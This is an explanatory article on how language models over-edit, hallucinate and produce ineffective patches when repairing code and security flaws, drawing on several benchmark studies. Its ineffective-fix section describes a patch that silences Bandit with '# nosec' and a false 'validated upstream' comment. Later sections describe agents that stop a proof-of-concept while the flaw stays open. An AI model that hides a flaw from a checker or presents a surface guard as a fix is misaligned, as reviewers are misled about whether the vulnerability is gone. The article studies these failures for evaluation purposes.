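# Hallucinated and unnecessary edits in code repair by language models, and whether re-checking with a static analyser reduces them

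## What is a hallucinated or unnecessary edit?

When a language model repairs a program, an unnecessary edit is a change that the repair did not require, whether or not it does harm. A hallucinated edit is a change based on something untrue, such as a flaw or function that does not exist. Both occur when developers ask a model to fix a security flaw, which is a mistake that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal private data or run a command. The model produces a patch, which is a change to the source code that should remove the flaw. Many repair systems then run an automatic checker on the patched code and send any remaining warnings back to the model to try to catch bad patches. A check that catches one kind of error may miss another, so it is hard to say how much this helps without first separating the ways a patch can go wrong.

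### What an analyser reports

The Python function below reads settings from a file in YAML, a plain-text format that many programs use for configuration. Suppose users of a website upload these files, and honest users put only ordinary text, numbers and lists in them.

```python
import yaml

def read_settings(stream):
    data = yaml.load(stream, Loader=yaml.Loader)
    return data.get("settings", {})
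```

The problem is `yaml.Loader`, the part of the PyYAML library that turns YAML text into Python objects. It will build any object that the text names, and can call any Python function to do so. PyYAML's maintainers demonstrate the attack with one line of YAML that calls `os.system`, Python's function for running commands on the machine. A user who uploads such a file can run commands on the server.

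Bandit, a free static analyser for Python, reports this line. A static analyser inspects source code without running it and produces an alert for each pattern that may be a flaw. Semgrep and CodeQL are two others, and cover many languages. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bandit parses code into an abstract syntax tree, a structure in which every call, name and argument is a separate node, and then analyses the nodes. Here one node is a call to `yaml.load`, and below it is an argument called `Loader` with the value `yaml.Loader`. Bandit's rule B506 matches calls to `yaml.load` that lack a safe loader, so Bandit prints an alert. The alert gives the line number, a severity of medium and a confidence of high, and recommends considering `yaml.safe_load()` instead.

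The rule checks the form of the call but not where the text comes from. In a sample from *B506*, Bandit's manual page for the rule, the program creates YAML from a fixed dictionary and loads it on the next line. An outsider can't change that text, but Bandit still reports the call with the same medium severity and high confidence.

A false alarm is an alert on code that has no real flaw, and it often can't be identified from the source file alone. Whether an alert is false can depend on which version of a library is installed. Hardaway (2022), in *Fully loaded*, ran known attacks against successive PyYAML releases and found that a plain `yaml.load(stream)`, with no loader named, resisted all of them after version 5.4. Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep still reported that call at the time. It can also depend on who supplies the data. In *Please use yaml.safe_load_all rather than load_all*, a developer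 signing as puiterwijk asked one open-source project to switch to the safe function. A maintainer agreed, but pointed out that the program loaded only policy files under the administrator's control.

In the example above the alert is real. Strangers supply the files, and Hardaway found `yaml.Loader` unsafe in every release.

### Repair with and without a re-scan

The simplest way to repair code with a model is single-pass repair, in which the model writes one patch and nothing checks it. The alternative is a detect-repair-validate loop, in which an analyser finds flaws, a model patches them, and the analyser scans the patched code again (a re-scan). The loop repeats until no alerts remain or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

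Alrashedy and colleagues built an early system of this sort. Their model wrote some code, Bandit scanned it, and the model proposed several solutions based on Bandit's report. The model then revised the code according to each solution until Bandit found no problems or the loop reached its limit on rounds. *SecureFixAgent* (Gajjar, Subramaniakuppusamy and colleagues, 2025) did much to spread the claim that such a loop also reduces spurious edits. Other loops use a different check. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, reran a security test and the program's ordinary functional tests after each patch.

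### Five patches

A model that receives `read_settings` and Bandit's alert needs to change one name.

```python
    data = yaml.load(stream, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)
```

This is the minimal repair, the smallest change that removes the flaw and keeps the intended behaviour. `SafeLoader` builds only simple objects such as numbers and lists, and none of Hardaway's attacks worked on it in any release. Semgrep's rule for the same flaw, *avoid-pyyaml-load*, includes an automatic fix of about this size, which replaces the text `unsafe_load` with `safe_load`.

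Switching to the safe loader does not always keep the intended behaviour, because that loader reads only a subset of YAML. A program whose files use other YAML features would stop working. The maintainers of MkDocs, a tool that builds documentation websites, declined to switch for roughly this reason, judging that the benefits of their own loader outweighed the risk. The one-name change is enough for plain settings files.

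A model may instead return something like this:

```python
import logging
import yaml

logger = logging.getLogger(__name__)

def read_settings(stream):
    if stream is None:
        raise ValueError("No settings file given")
    try:
        data = yaml.safe_load(stream)
    except yaml.YAMLError:
        logger.error("Could not parse settings")
        return {}
    if not isinstance(data, dict):
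        return {}
    logger.info("Loaded settings: %s", data)
    return data.get("settings", {})
```

This patch also removes the flaw, but it adds eleven lines that the repair didn't need. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses the term over-editing for a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal repair. In its opening example, a function has a one-line error at a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, type conversions and code to resample a curve. Both this version and the one-line repair passed all five of the task's tests. Extra validation like this was also the most common unnecessary addition when Zhu and colleagues categorised the largest over-edits from five leading models.

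A model can over-edit code without misunderstanding it. Uploaded files can be malformed, and a programmer might want some of the added checks, but the request was to fix one flaw.

A patch can also look like a repair and leave the flaw where it was:

```python
def read_settings(stream):
    text = stream.read()
    if "os.system" in text:
        raise ValueError("Unsafe YAML")
    data = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
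    return data.get("settings", {})
```

This is an ineffective fix. The filter stops the PyYAML maintainers' demonstration because it contains the string `os.system`. But one of the attack texts Hardaway collected splits that name in two and uses Python's `eval` to reach the same function, so the string never appears and the filter lets the file through.

A quieter version of the same failure changes no working code at all:

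```python
    # Input is validated upstream
    data = yaml.load(stream, Loader=yaml.Loader)  # nosec
```

Bandit skips any line that carries the comment `# nosec`. According to Bandit's *Configuration* manual page, the comment is for lines that somebody has reviewed and found acceptable. On this line it hides a real flaw. Bandit reports nothing, but the program runs as before and is still vulnerable to the same attack. A bare `# nosec` can also hide a different flaw that somebody adds to the line later, which is why Bandit accepts a longer form that names the rule to ignore.

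The last patch answers an alert on a different line of code, one that was safe to begin with:

```python
    data = yaml.load(stream, yaml.SafeLoader)   # before
    data = yaml.safe_load(stream)               # after
```

Bandit used to flag the upper line because its rule looked for the loader only among arguments passed by name, and this call passes it by position. The bug report *False-positive when Loader= not used in yaml.load(foo, yaml.SafeLoader)* describes the error, and Brown corrected the rule in *Fix a false positive condition yaml_load*. A model that rewrote the call before the fix made a needless repair, which is a patch made in response to a false alarm. This one is harmless because both lines do the same thing, but others could do damage. Hinds found that Bandit also flagged a call to `json.load` as an unsafe `yaml.load` (*Bandit reports 'json.load' as 'yaml.load'*). The alert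 included the standard advice to consider `yaml.safe_load()`, and a model that followed it would have put a YAML parser where the program needed a JSON one. Bandit's developers have fixed that error as well.

### Where the classes overlap

An edit is hallucinated if it rests on a false premise, whatever it does to the code, so the category overlaps with the cases above. The `# nosec` patch is an ineffective fix, and if nothing upstream validates the input, it is also a hallucinated edit because its comment refers to a check that does not exist. The rewrite of the safe call also rests on a nonexistent flaw, but the model took that error from Bandit. A model can introduce a false premise without an alert, too. If asked to fix `read_settings`, it might write `Loader=yaml.SecureLoader`. PyYAML has no loader of that name, so the function would crash on every upload.

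Over-editing by definition covers only repairs that work, so an ineffective fix doesn't count as over-editing even if it contains unnecessary edits. A study that measures over-editing will therefore leave out a patch that adds thirty lines of logging but keeps `yaml.Loader`.

Papers often call all of these edits "hallucinations". Gajjar and colleagues define hallucinated fixes as changes that are valid code but fail to remove the flaw, or that introduce new ones. By that definition, the filter on `os.system` is a hallucination and the eleven surplus lines are not, unless one of them introduces a new flaw. A reader who takes the word to mean that a model made something up would probably classify the two patches differently, or count neither as a hallucination. So a fall in "hallucinations" in one study may have little to do with a fall in another.

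The classes also require different evidence. To show that a fix is ineffective, one has to attack the patched program, or at least find an attack that would work. To show over-editing, one has to compare the patch with a known minimal repair. To show that a repair was needless, one has to establish that the original alert was false, which may depend on facts that aren't in the patch, as with the administrator's policy files.

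### Why unneeded changes matter in security work

The most obvious problem with unnecessary edits is that they take time to review. A reviewer has only one name to look up in the minimal repair to `read_settings`, but in the long version has to work out what each new branch does, whether it is safe, and whether any other part of the program relied on the old behaviour. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a second paper that treats over-editing as a basic weakness of model repair, adds that the absolute number of changed lines matters as well as the share, since ten lines changed out of thirty probably burden a maintainer more than one out of three. The extra review time adds up quickly when an analyser has produced hundreds of alerts and a model has written a patch for each.

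A patch can also cause regressions, where something that worked before no longer does. The original function raised an error on a file it could not parse, but the long version returns an empty set of settings and carries on. If the project's only test loads a well-formed file, it passes either way, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a large patch makes such a change easier to miss. Cheng counted some regressions in a trial where two models repaired flaws in web applications written in three languages. With a second attempt allowed, repair broke one previously passing functional test in three of the six pairings of model and language. That is a small number, but each application had only 8 to 15 functional tests, and Cheng did not count subtler changes in behaviour or newly introduced flaws.

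An unnecessary edit can also introduce a new vulnerability while the patch fixes an old one. The long version of `read_settings` adds two problems that are unrelated to `yaml.load`. It writes the whole contents of every file to the log, so if a user's settings include a mail server password, everyone who can read the log can now see it. And if a setting turns on a protection that is off by default, a damaged file now leaves that protection off without giving the calling code an error.

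## How much do language models over-edit when they repair ordinary bugs?

The long version of `read_settings` was an invented example. To measure how often models write patches like it, researchers need bugs with a known minimal repair, which most real bugs lack. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted the bugs themselves. They took 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with correct solutions and tests, and damaged each solution in one or two places. A typical change turned `<` into `<=`, shifted a list index by one or reversed a sort order. They kept a task only if the damaged function failed its tests, and treated undoing the damage as the minimal repair.

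Half of these repairs change a single token (one word, number or symbol of code), and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten executable lines, and the longest has 34.

### Excess edit distance

The study's main measure compares the size of the model's edit with the size of the minimal one:

```
E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

C is the corrupted function the model receives, G is the "gold" version with the damage undone, and M is the function the model returns. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. An excess of zero means the model changed about as much code as the repair required.

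Suppose this function should count everyone aged 18 or over:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    n = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age > 18:
            n += 1
    return n
```

The body has 18 tokens. The minimal repair replaces `>` with `>=`, so d(G, C) is 1/18, or 0.06. Now suppose a model makes that change and also adds a check at the top:

```python
    if ages is None:
        return 0
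```

The check adds seven tokens, so M has 25 tokens and is eight edits from C. Therefore d(M, C) is 8/25, or 0.32, and the excess is 0.26.

A different model might replace the whole body with `return sum(1 for age in ages if age >= 18)`. This is shorter than the original, and many programmers would prefer it. But it is 12 token edits from C, so d(M, C) is 12/18 and the excess is 0.61. Excess edit distance measures how far a repair departs from the existing code, whether or not the new code is better.

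Because the formula divides by length, the same addition produces a smaller excess in a longer function. At the benchmark's average length of 110 tokens, the `None` check would give an excess of only 0.06.

Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow, adding one for each branch or loop and more if it is nested inside another. In `count_adults`, the loop scores 1 and the `if` inside it scores 2. The `None` check raises the total from 3 to 4, so the added complexity, M's score minus G's, is 1. This measure identifies small patches that add a lot of branching.

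Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score for returning the broken function untouched.

### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning before it answers. The average excess was 0.195. The table shows some of the settings with reasoning.

| Model | Share of repairs that pass | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
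|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 76% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 High | 71% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5 High's average excess was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 High. If the models only inserted code when fixing a one-token bug in a 110-token function, those averages would correspond to about 47 surplus tokens for GPT-5.5 High and nine for Claude Opus 4.7 High. The models that edited least also passed most often, so the table gives no sign that small edits reduced correctness.

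Zhu and colleagues compared models more directly on the one-line boundary error that GPT-5.4 answered with 60 new lines. They sent the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Since the task was identical, the difference must come mostly from the models.

Newer models don't reliably over-edit less. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek's got steadily worse when run without reasoning, with an excess of 0.201 for V3, 0.235 for V3.1 and 0.275 for V3.2. Larger models don't reliably over-edit less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion.

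Zhu and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning, using only the tasks that both versions solved. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7, and made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex.

Models over-edited some types of bug more than others. On an enlarged set of 2,000 damaged programs, errors in slice bounds (such as `x[1:5]` instead of `x[0:5]`) produced the largest excess, 0.353. Models also fixed these errors most often, in 87% of attempts, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause is ambiguity, because a wrong index can suggest that the function lacks input checks, which the model then adds.

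### What the largest over-edits contain

Five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs on the enlarged set. Zhu and colleagues selected the 530 with an excess of 0.5 or more and had GPT-5.5 label what each added, using categories they had fixed in advance. A repair could have several labels.

| Pattern | Share | Minimal repair in one example | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Correct one condition so that the function accepts numeric strings | Added JSON parsing, handling for several input types, checks for infinite values and new plot labels |
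| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again | 63.2% | Correct a check for empty input | Replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Correct a condition, the loop timing and an index | Wrote processor measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion: extra plotting or reporting | 23.6% | Correct a sample size and an index | Built a richer plot with a new curve, legend and grid |
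| Dependency fallback: backup resources or data | 3.2% | Correct a word count and remove a useless sort argument | Added a hard-coded list of common words in case the usual one was missing |

These 530 repairs are the extreme cases, about 6% of those that passed. A third of the passing repairs changed no more code than the minimal repair, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530. Without its repairs, defensive generalisation falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites overtake it as the most common pattern, at 69.7%.

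Contract drift is probably the most worrying pattern, because another program that reads the measurements line by line would stop working even though the tests pass. It also occurs in smaller patches. In a second round of labelling that covered all 8,195 repairs, it appeared in 18% of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1, and in 29% of those between 0.1 and 0.3. These shares are rough, because when five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed only moderately on contract drift, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other patterns, kappa was at least 0.66.

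### Human checks and limits

Excess edit distance is a good guide to which of two patches people would rather review. Three programmers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. The majority found the patch with the smaller excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of decided cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added complexity matched their choices less often, in 73% and 69% of cases.

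A large edit may be a reasonable alternative fix rather than an over-edit. One annotator audited 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% were over-edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%), so relying on a high excess score alone would wrongly label roughly one in six of these patches as over-edits.

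The wording of the prompt may also have inflated the results. It ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably read "complete" as a request to add code. Adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131.

The larger limits come from the design. The functions are short, a program injected the bugs, and each repair is local by construction. None of the tasks involves a security fix. In security work, the flaw is often a missing input check, so defensive generalisation would be much harder to distinguish from the repair than it is here.

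### Counting the lines that a fix needed

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai and colleagues, 2026) also plants bugs in correct programs, but it has language models write them and puts up to four in one program. It scores a patch on two things. Bug-level recall is the share of the planted bugs that the patch fixes. Edit-level precision is the share of its changed lines that were necessary:

```
precision = (sum of |E_i| over the bugs that the patch fixes) / |Ê|
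```

Here |E_i| is the number of lines in the reference fix for bug i, and |Ê| is the number of lines that the model changed. To decide whether the patch fixes a bug, the benchmark applies the reference fixes for all the other bugs, inserts the model's edits for this one and runs the tests. The version of `count_adults` with the `None` check changes three lines when one was enough, so its precision is 33%. The `sum` version changes all five lines of the body, so its precision is 20%. The published scores are slightly more lenient because they allow one or two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

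Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests about 76% of the time on single-line bugs, but precision was 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex. All models had instructions to make minimal edits. Without those instructions, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20% on a subset of the tasks.

The 40% is low partly because Chai and colleagues removed every program that at least seven of their nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex reached 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 78%, so the figures are higher but the gap between the models remains. Later models showed a similar gap on bugs that span several lines, where GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with a precision of 61%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% with a precision of 78%.

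Chai and colleagues inspected a sample of 240 imperfect patches by hand and found unnecessary edits that looked different from those in the taxonomy above. Among the patches that fixed every bug but changed too much, 66.8% altered neighbouring code that was already correct, and only 9.8% added redundant checks. These shares aren't directly comparable with the taxonomy's, since Zhu and colleagues allowed several labels per patch and looked only at the largest over-edits. The instruction to edit minimally may also have led the models to add fewer checks. Even so, assuming that over-editing mostly means extra validation would be a mistake.

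Chai and colleagues let models revise a failed patch up to three times, stopping as soon as the tests passed. In one version the model saw only its earlier attempts, and in another it also saw the tests and their error messages. Both versions produced more passing patches, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when the model could see the error messages. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. A loop that stops when the tests pass gives the model no reason to keep its patch small. The experiment used a test suite rather than a static analyser to check the patches.

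Large rewrites may also be more likely to hide mistakes. Chai and colleagues took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with larger hidden test suites. LeetCode rejected four, which had an average precision of 0.25, against 0.45 for the accepted patches. Four cases are too few to establish much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

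Other papers combine size and correctness differently. *QiMeng-PRepair* counts a repair as a success only if it passes the tests and changes at most *p* times as many lines as the reference fix. GPT-4 passed 84.5% of the Python tasks on its first attempt, but only 52.2% with *p* set to 1, which allows no more changed lines than the reference fix. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports average edit distance and a score for how much of the stable code survives.

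### Whole repositories and newer models

All of these measures need a reference fix, and most of the tasks are single functions or short programs. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied agents working on whole software projects, including more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They collected 6,728 successful patches from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. Necessity precision is the share of blocks needed to pass the tests.

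The results are much more favourable to the models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's own developers had, but 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% were documentation, and a reviewer might welcome both. In the code itself, an average of 11% of the blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and only three left more, all of them versions of Gemini Flash.

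Part of the difference from the earlier studies comes from how over-editing is measured. Under this method, the `None` check in `count_adults` is a separate block, and removing it breaks no test, so that patch scores 50%. The `sum` version is a single block, and removing it brings the bug back, so that patch scores 100% even though it replaced every line. Necessity precision detects additions that are separate from the fix, but not rewrites that contain the fix. Such rewrites were common among the over-edits that Zhu and colleagues found.

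Whether models or developers over-edit more also depends on the check used to decide which edits are needed. The models did 2.3 percentage points better than developers under the original check, but 4.5 points worse under a stricter one, in which Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. The stricter check favours the developers almost by construction, since it uses their own patch as the standard, while the original ignores any needed behaviour that the tests don't cover. SWE-bench Verified may also be in the models' training data, which could make their patches look more like the developers' than they would on new code.

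Although the average was 11%, about a quarter of the models' code blocks were unneeded when counted across all patches together, compared with a third of the developers'. Larger patches must therefore contain a disproportionate share of the unneeded blocks. Models with similar success rates also left quite different numbers of unneeded blocks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

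The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix and only 4% while exploring the code or reproducing the bug, so very little of this code was left over from debugging. The task's own tests passed with or without the unneeded blocks, but most of the blocks changed how the program behaved. Goel and colleagues had a model write small test programs to compare each patch with and without the block, and the program behaved differently in 89% of cases, for example by raising an exception on a nearby input or by suppressing one.

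## What spurious changes do models make when they fix security flaws?

The studies of ordinary bugs measured surplus code in repairs that worked. It is harder to tell whether a repair to a security flaw works. An ordinary bug usually produces a wrong answer on everyday input, and a test can check for that. A security flaw may appear only on input that an attacker has built, and the person who reports it often supplies a single example. This proof-of-concept input (PoC) triggers the flaw in the unpatched program. A model can stop the PoC from working by removing the flaw or by blocking that one route to it, and rerunning the PoC doesn't show which of these the model did.

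### How PatchBench tests a patch

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used many more inputs to tell such patches apart. They gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to fix from 32 open-source projects in C and C++, languages in which a program can read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. The researchers compiled each program with a sanitizer, which stops the program when it misuses memory and prints a report. The report includes the crash stack, a list of the functions in progress when the program stopped.

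Each agent received the source code, the sanitizer's report and the PoC. It could edit and compile the program and rerun the PoC until its budget ran out, which was $5 per task for most agents. Its instructions were to fix the root cause and leave unrelated code alone.

Shen and colleagues then generated more inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer started from the PoC, followed its path through the program for a while and then branched off. Another explored the program more widely. Each ran for ten minutes per flaw. The researchers ran the resulting inputs on the vulnerable program and on a copy with a reference fix. They kept inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program as crashing inputs, and those that crashed neither version as benign inputs. The fuzzer that started from the PoC contributed a median of 33 new crashing inputs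 per flaw, and the other a median of four.

To count as solved, a task needed a patch that met four conditions:

1. No crashing input still triggers the sanitizer.
2. No benign input triggers it either, since a patch can introduce a new memory error.
3. On benign inputs, the program's output, such as decoded values or generated files, matches the output of the copy with the reference fix.
4. The program passes every unit test that the copy with the reference fix passes.

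The reference fixes are close to minimal repairs. Shen and colleagues started from the developers' patches and checked each by hand. They discarded tasks where the patch missed the root cause. More often, the patch fixed the flaw but also contained unrelated changes, which they removed.

PatchBench is harder than a random sample of flaws. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose original fix lies outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find the right function just by reading the report. In SEC-bench, an older benchmark, only 92 of the 300 tasks meet this condition. Shen and colleagues also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, because a model may remember the original fix from its training data. On SEC-bench, 22% to 28% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' patches, compared with at most 1.4% on PatchBench.

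### From 97% to just over half

The table gives results for seven of the agents and the average for all 11. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models. Atlantis and Buttercup finished in the top three of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Passes all benign checks | Solved |
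|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
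| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

The top three agents each stopped over 97% of the PoCs but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. Across all 11 agents, rerunning the PoC alone gave a solve rate of 83.1%, which is 1.83 times the actual rate of 45.3%. It also ranked GPT-5 far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks.

On benign inputs, an average of 95.7% of the patches passed the check for new memory errors, but only 75.5% produced the right output and 79.9% passed the unit tests. Comparing outputs with a reference could reject a good patch that works differently, so Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all 18 were wrong.

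Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, almost a third of the total.

Better models may help more. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compared agents over time on 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. A Claude Code agent from 2025 patched about 52% correctly, and the best agents of early 2026 patched about 71%. Unlike PatchBench's flaws, these did not have to lie outside the crash stack, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. The rise still suggests that PatchBench's scores will soon be out of date.

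### What the failed patches do

Shen and colleagues looked for patterns among the patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. Codex wrote 81 of these, Claude Code wrote 87, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 72.

The agents most often failed by adding a bounds check, a null check or an early return near the line where the program crashed, without fixing the code that produced the bad value. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex failures, 47 of the 87 from Claude Code and 39 of the 72 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex resized an array just before the write that overflowed it. This protected that array, but with other inputs, the same malformed values still reached different arrays further on.

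Some patches stop every known crash but repair the wrong place, so the program gives wrong results. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, but the library then returned a different number of faces and a different mesh layout from the version with the reference fix.

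An agent can also delete the operation that crashes, or the whole feature around it. If a program releases the same memory twice, deleting the second release is a reasonable fix. But in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the entire block that extracts metadata from encrypted TLS connections.

The remaining kind of spurious change is a check so broad that it rejects valid input along with the attack. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from another study, in which a patch to PHP raises an error whenever the inputs look unusual and so breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Shen and colleagues saw this less often, because the agents' checks were usually too narrow.

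They give full counts only for guards at the symptom. Two of the other patterns can be partly counted from the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison. Of these, 15 made the repair in the wrong place and three used too broad a condition. The patterns also overlap, since a repair in the wrong place can both miss some attacks and change the output.

### The mruby case

CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in the small Ruby implementation mruby, shows how a guard can stop a crash but leave two problems behind. Shen and colleagues took the example from SEC-bench.

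Mruby compiles source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a virtual machine then carries out. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, and otherwise packs them all into an array that takes up a single slot.

The error is in the code that compiles certain assignments. When the call includes a keyword argument (one passed by name), that argument and the assigned value take up two slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line tests for 14 instead. In simplified form:

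```python
# Compiler, when the call has a keyword argument
if ordinary_args == 14:       # should be 13
    pack_into_array()

# Virtual machine
if total_args >= 15:
    args = read_as_array(first_slot)
```

Suppose a program makes such a call with 13 ordinary arguments. The compiler doesn't pack them. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments in total and treats the value in the first slot as the address of an array. That value is actually the first argument, perhaps a number, so the virtual machine reads memory it should not.

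The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. But the crash happens in the virtual machine, after the compiler has finished, so the compiler doesn't appear in the crash stack. The agent patched the place where the crash occurred, adding a check that the first slot contains an array before the virtual machine reads it as one.

This guard stops the PoC, which assigns to part of a string. It doesn't protect the other routines that read arguments, and a similar assignment to part of an array still reads memory out of bounds. The guard also fails if the first argument is an array. The check then passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list. The program continues with the wrong arguments and gives a wrong answer without crashing or reporting an error.

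Agents often patch near the crash. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack. Even among the 92 tasks where the developers fixed the bug elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches changed a function on the stack and passed the proof-of-concept (PoC) test.

### 1Password's FLAWED study

PatchBench covers memory errors in two languages. In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, which tested fewer flaws but a wider range. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

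Researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws, one each in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Spring AI framework and Google's Gemini CLI. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They chose complex cases, in which the real fix touched several files, functions or code paths.

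Each model tried to fix each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for every combination of nine prompts and three working modes. The modes ranged from a single unchecked attempt to free exploration, and the prompts varied in how much information they contained and whether it was true. Of the 6,480 resulting patches, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

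1Password sorted each patch into one of five outcome classes, S1 to S5. Its summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026, updated in October), puts 26.0% of patches in S1, 20.1% in S2 and 53.9% in the other three classes combined. 山下 (2026), in the Japanese news site ITmedia's *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, reports that 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one. The separate shares for S3, S4 and S5 follow by subtraction.

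| Class | Original flaw | Other effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Fixed | None | 26.0% |
| S2 | Fixed | Wrongly changes how the application behaves | 20.1% |
| S3 | Still open | No new vulnerability | 49.4% |
| S4 | Fixed | Adds a new vulnerability | 2.4% |
| S5 | Still open | Adds a new vulnerability | 2.1% |

Most of the bad patches therefore left the flaw open. In S2, some patches subtly changed how the application parses expressions, and others rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Some replaced a list of what to accept (an allowlist) with a list of what to reject (a denylist). A denylist is generally weaker because it can't stop an attack its author didn't think of.

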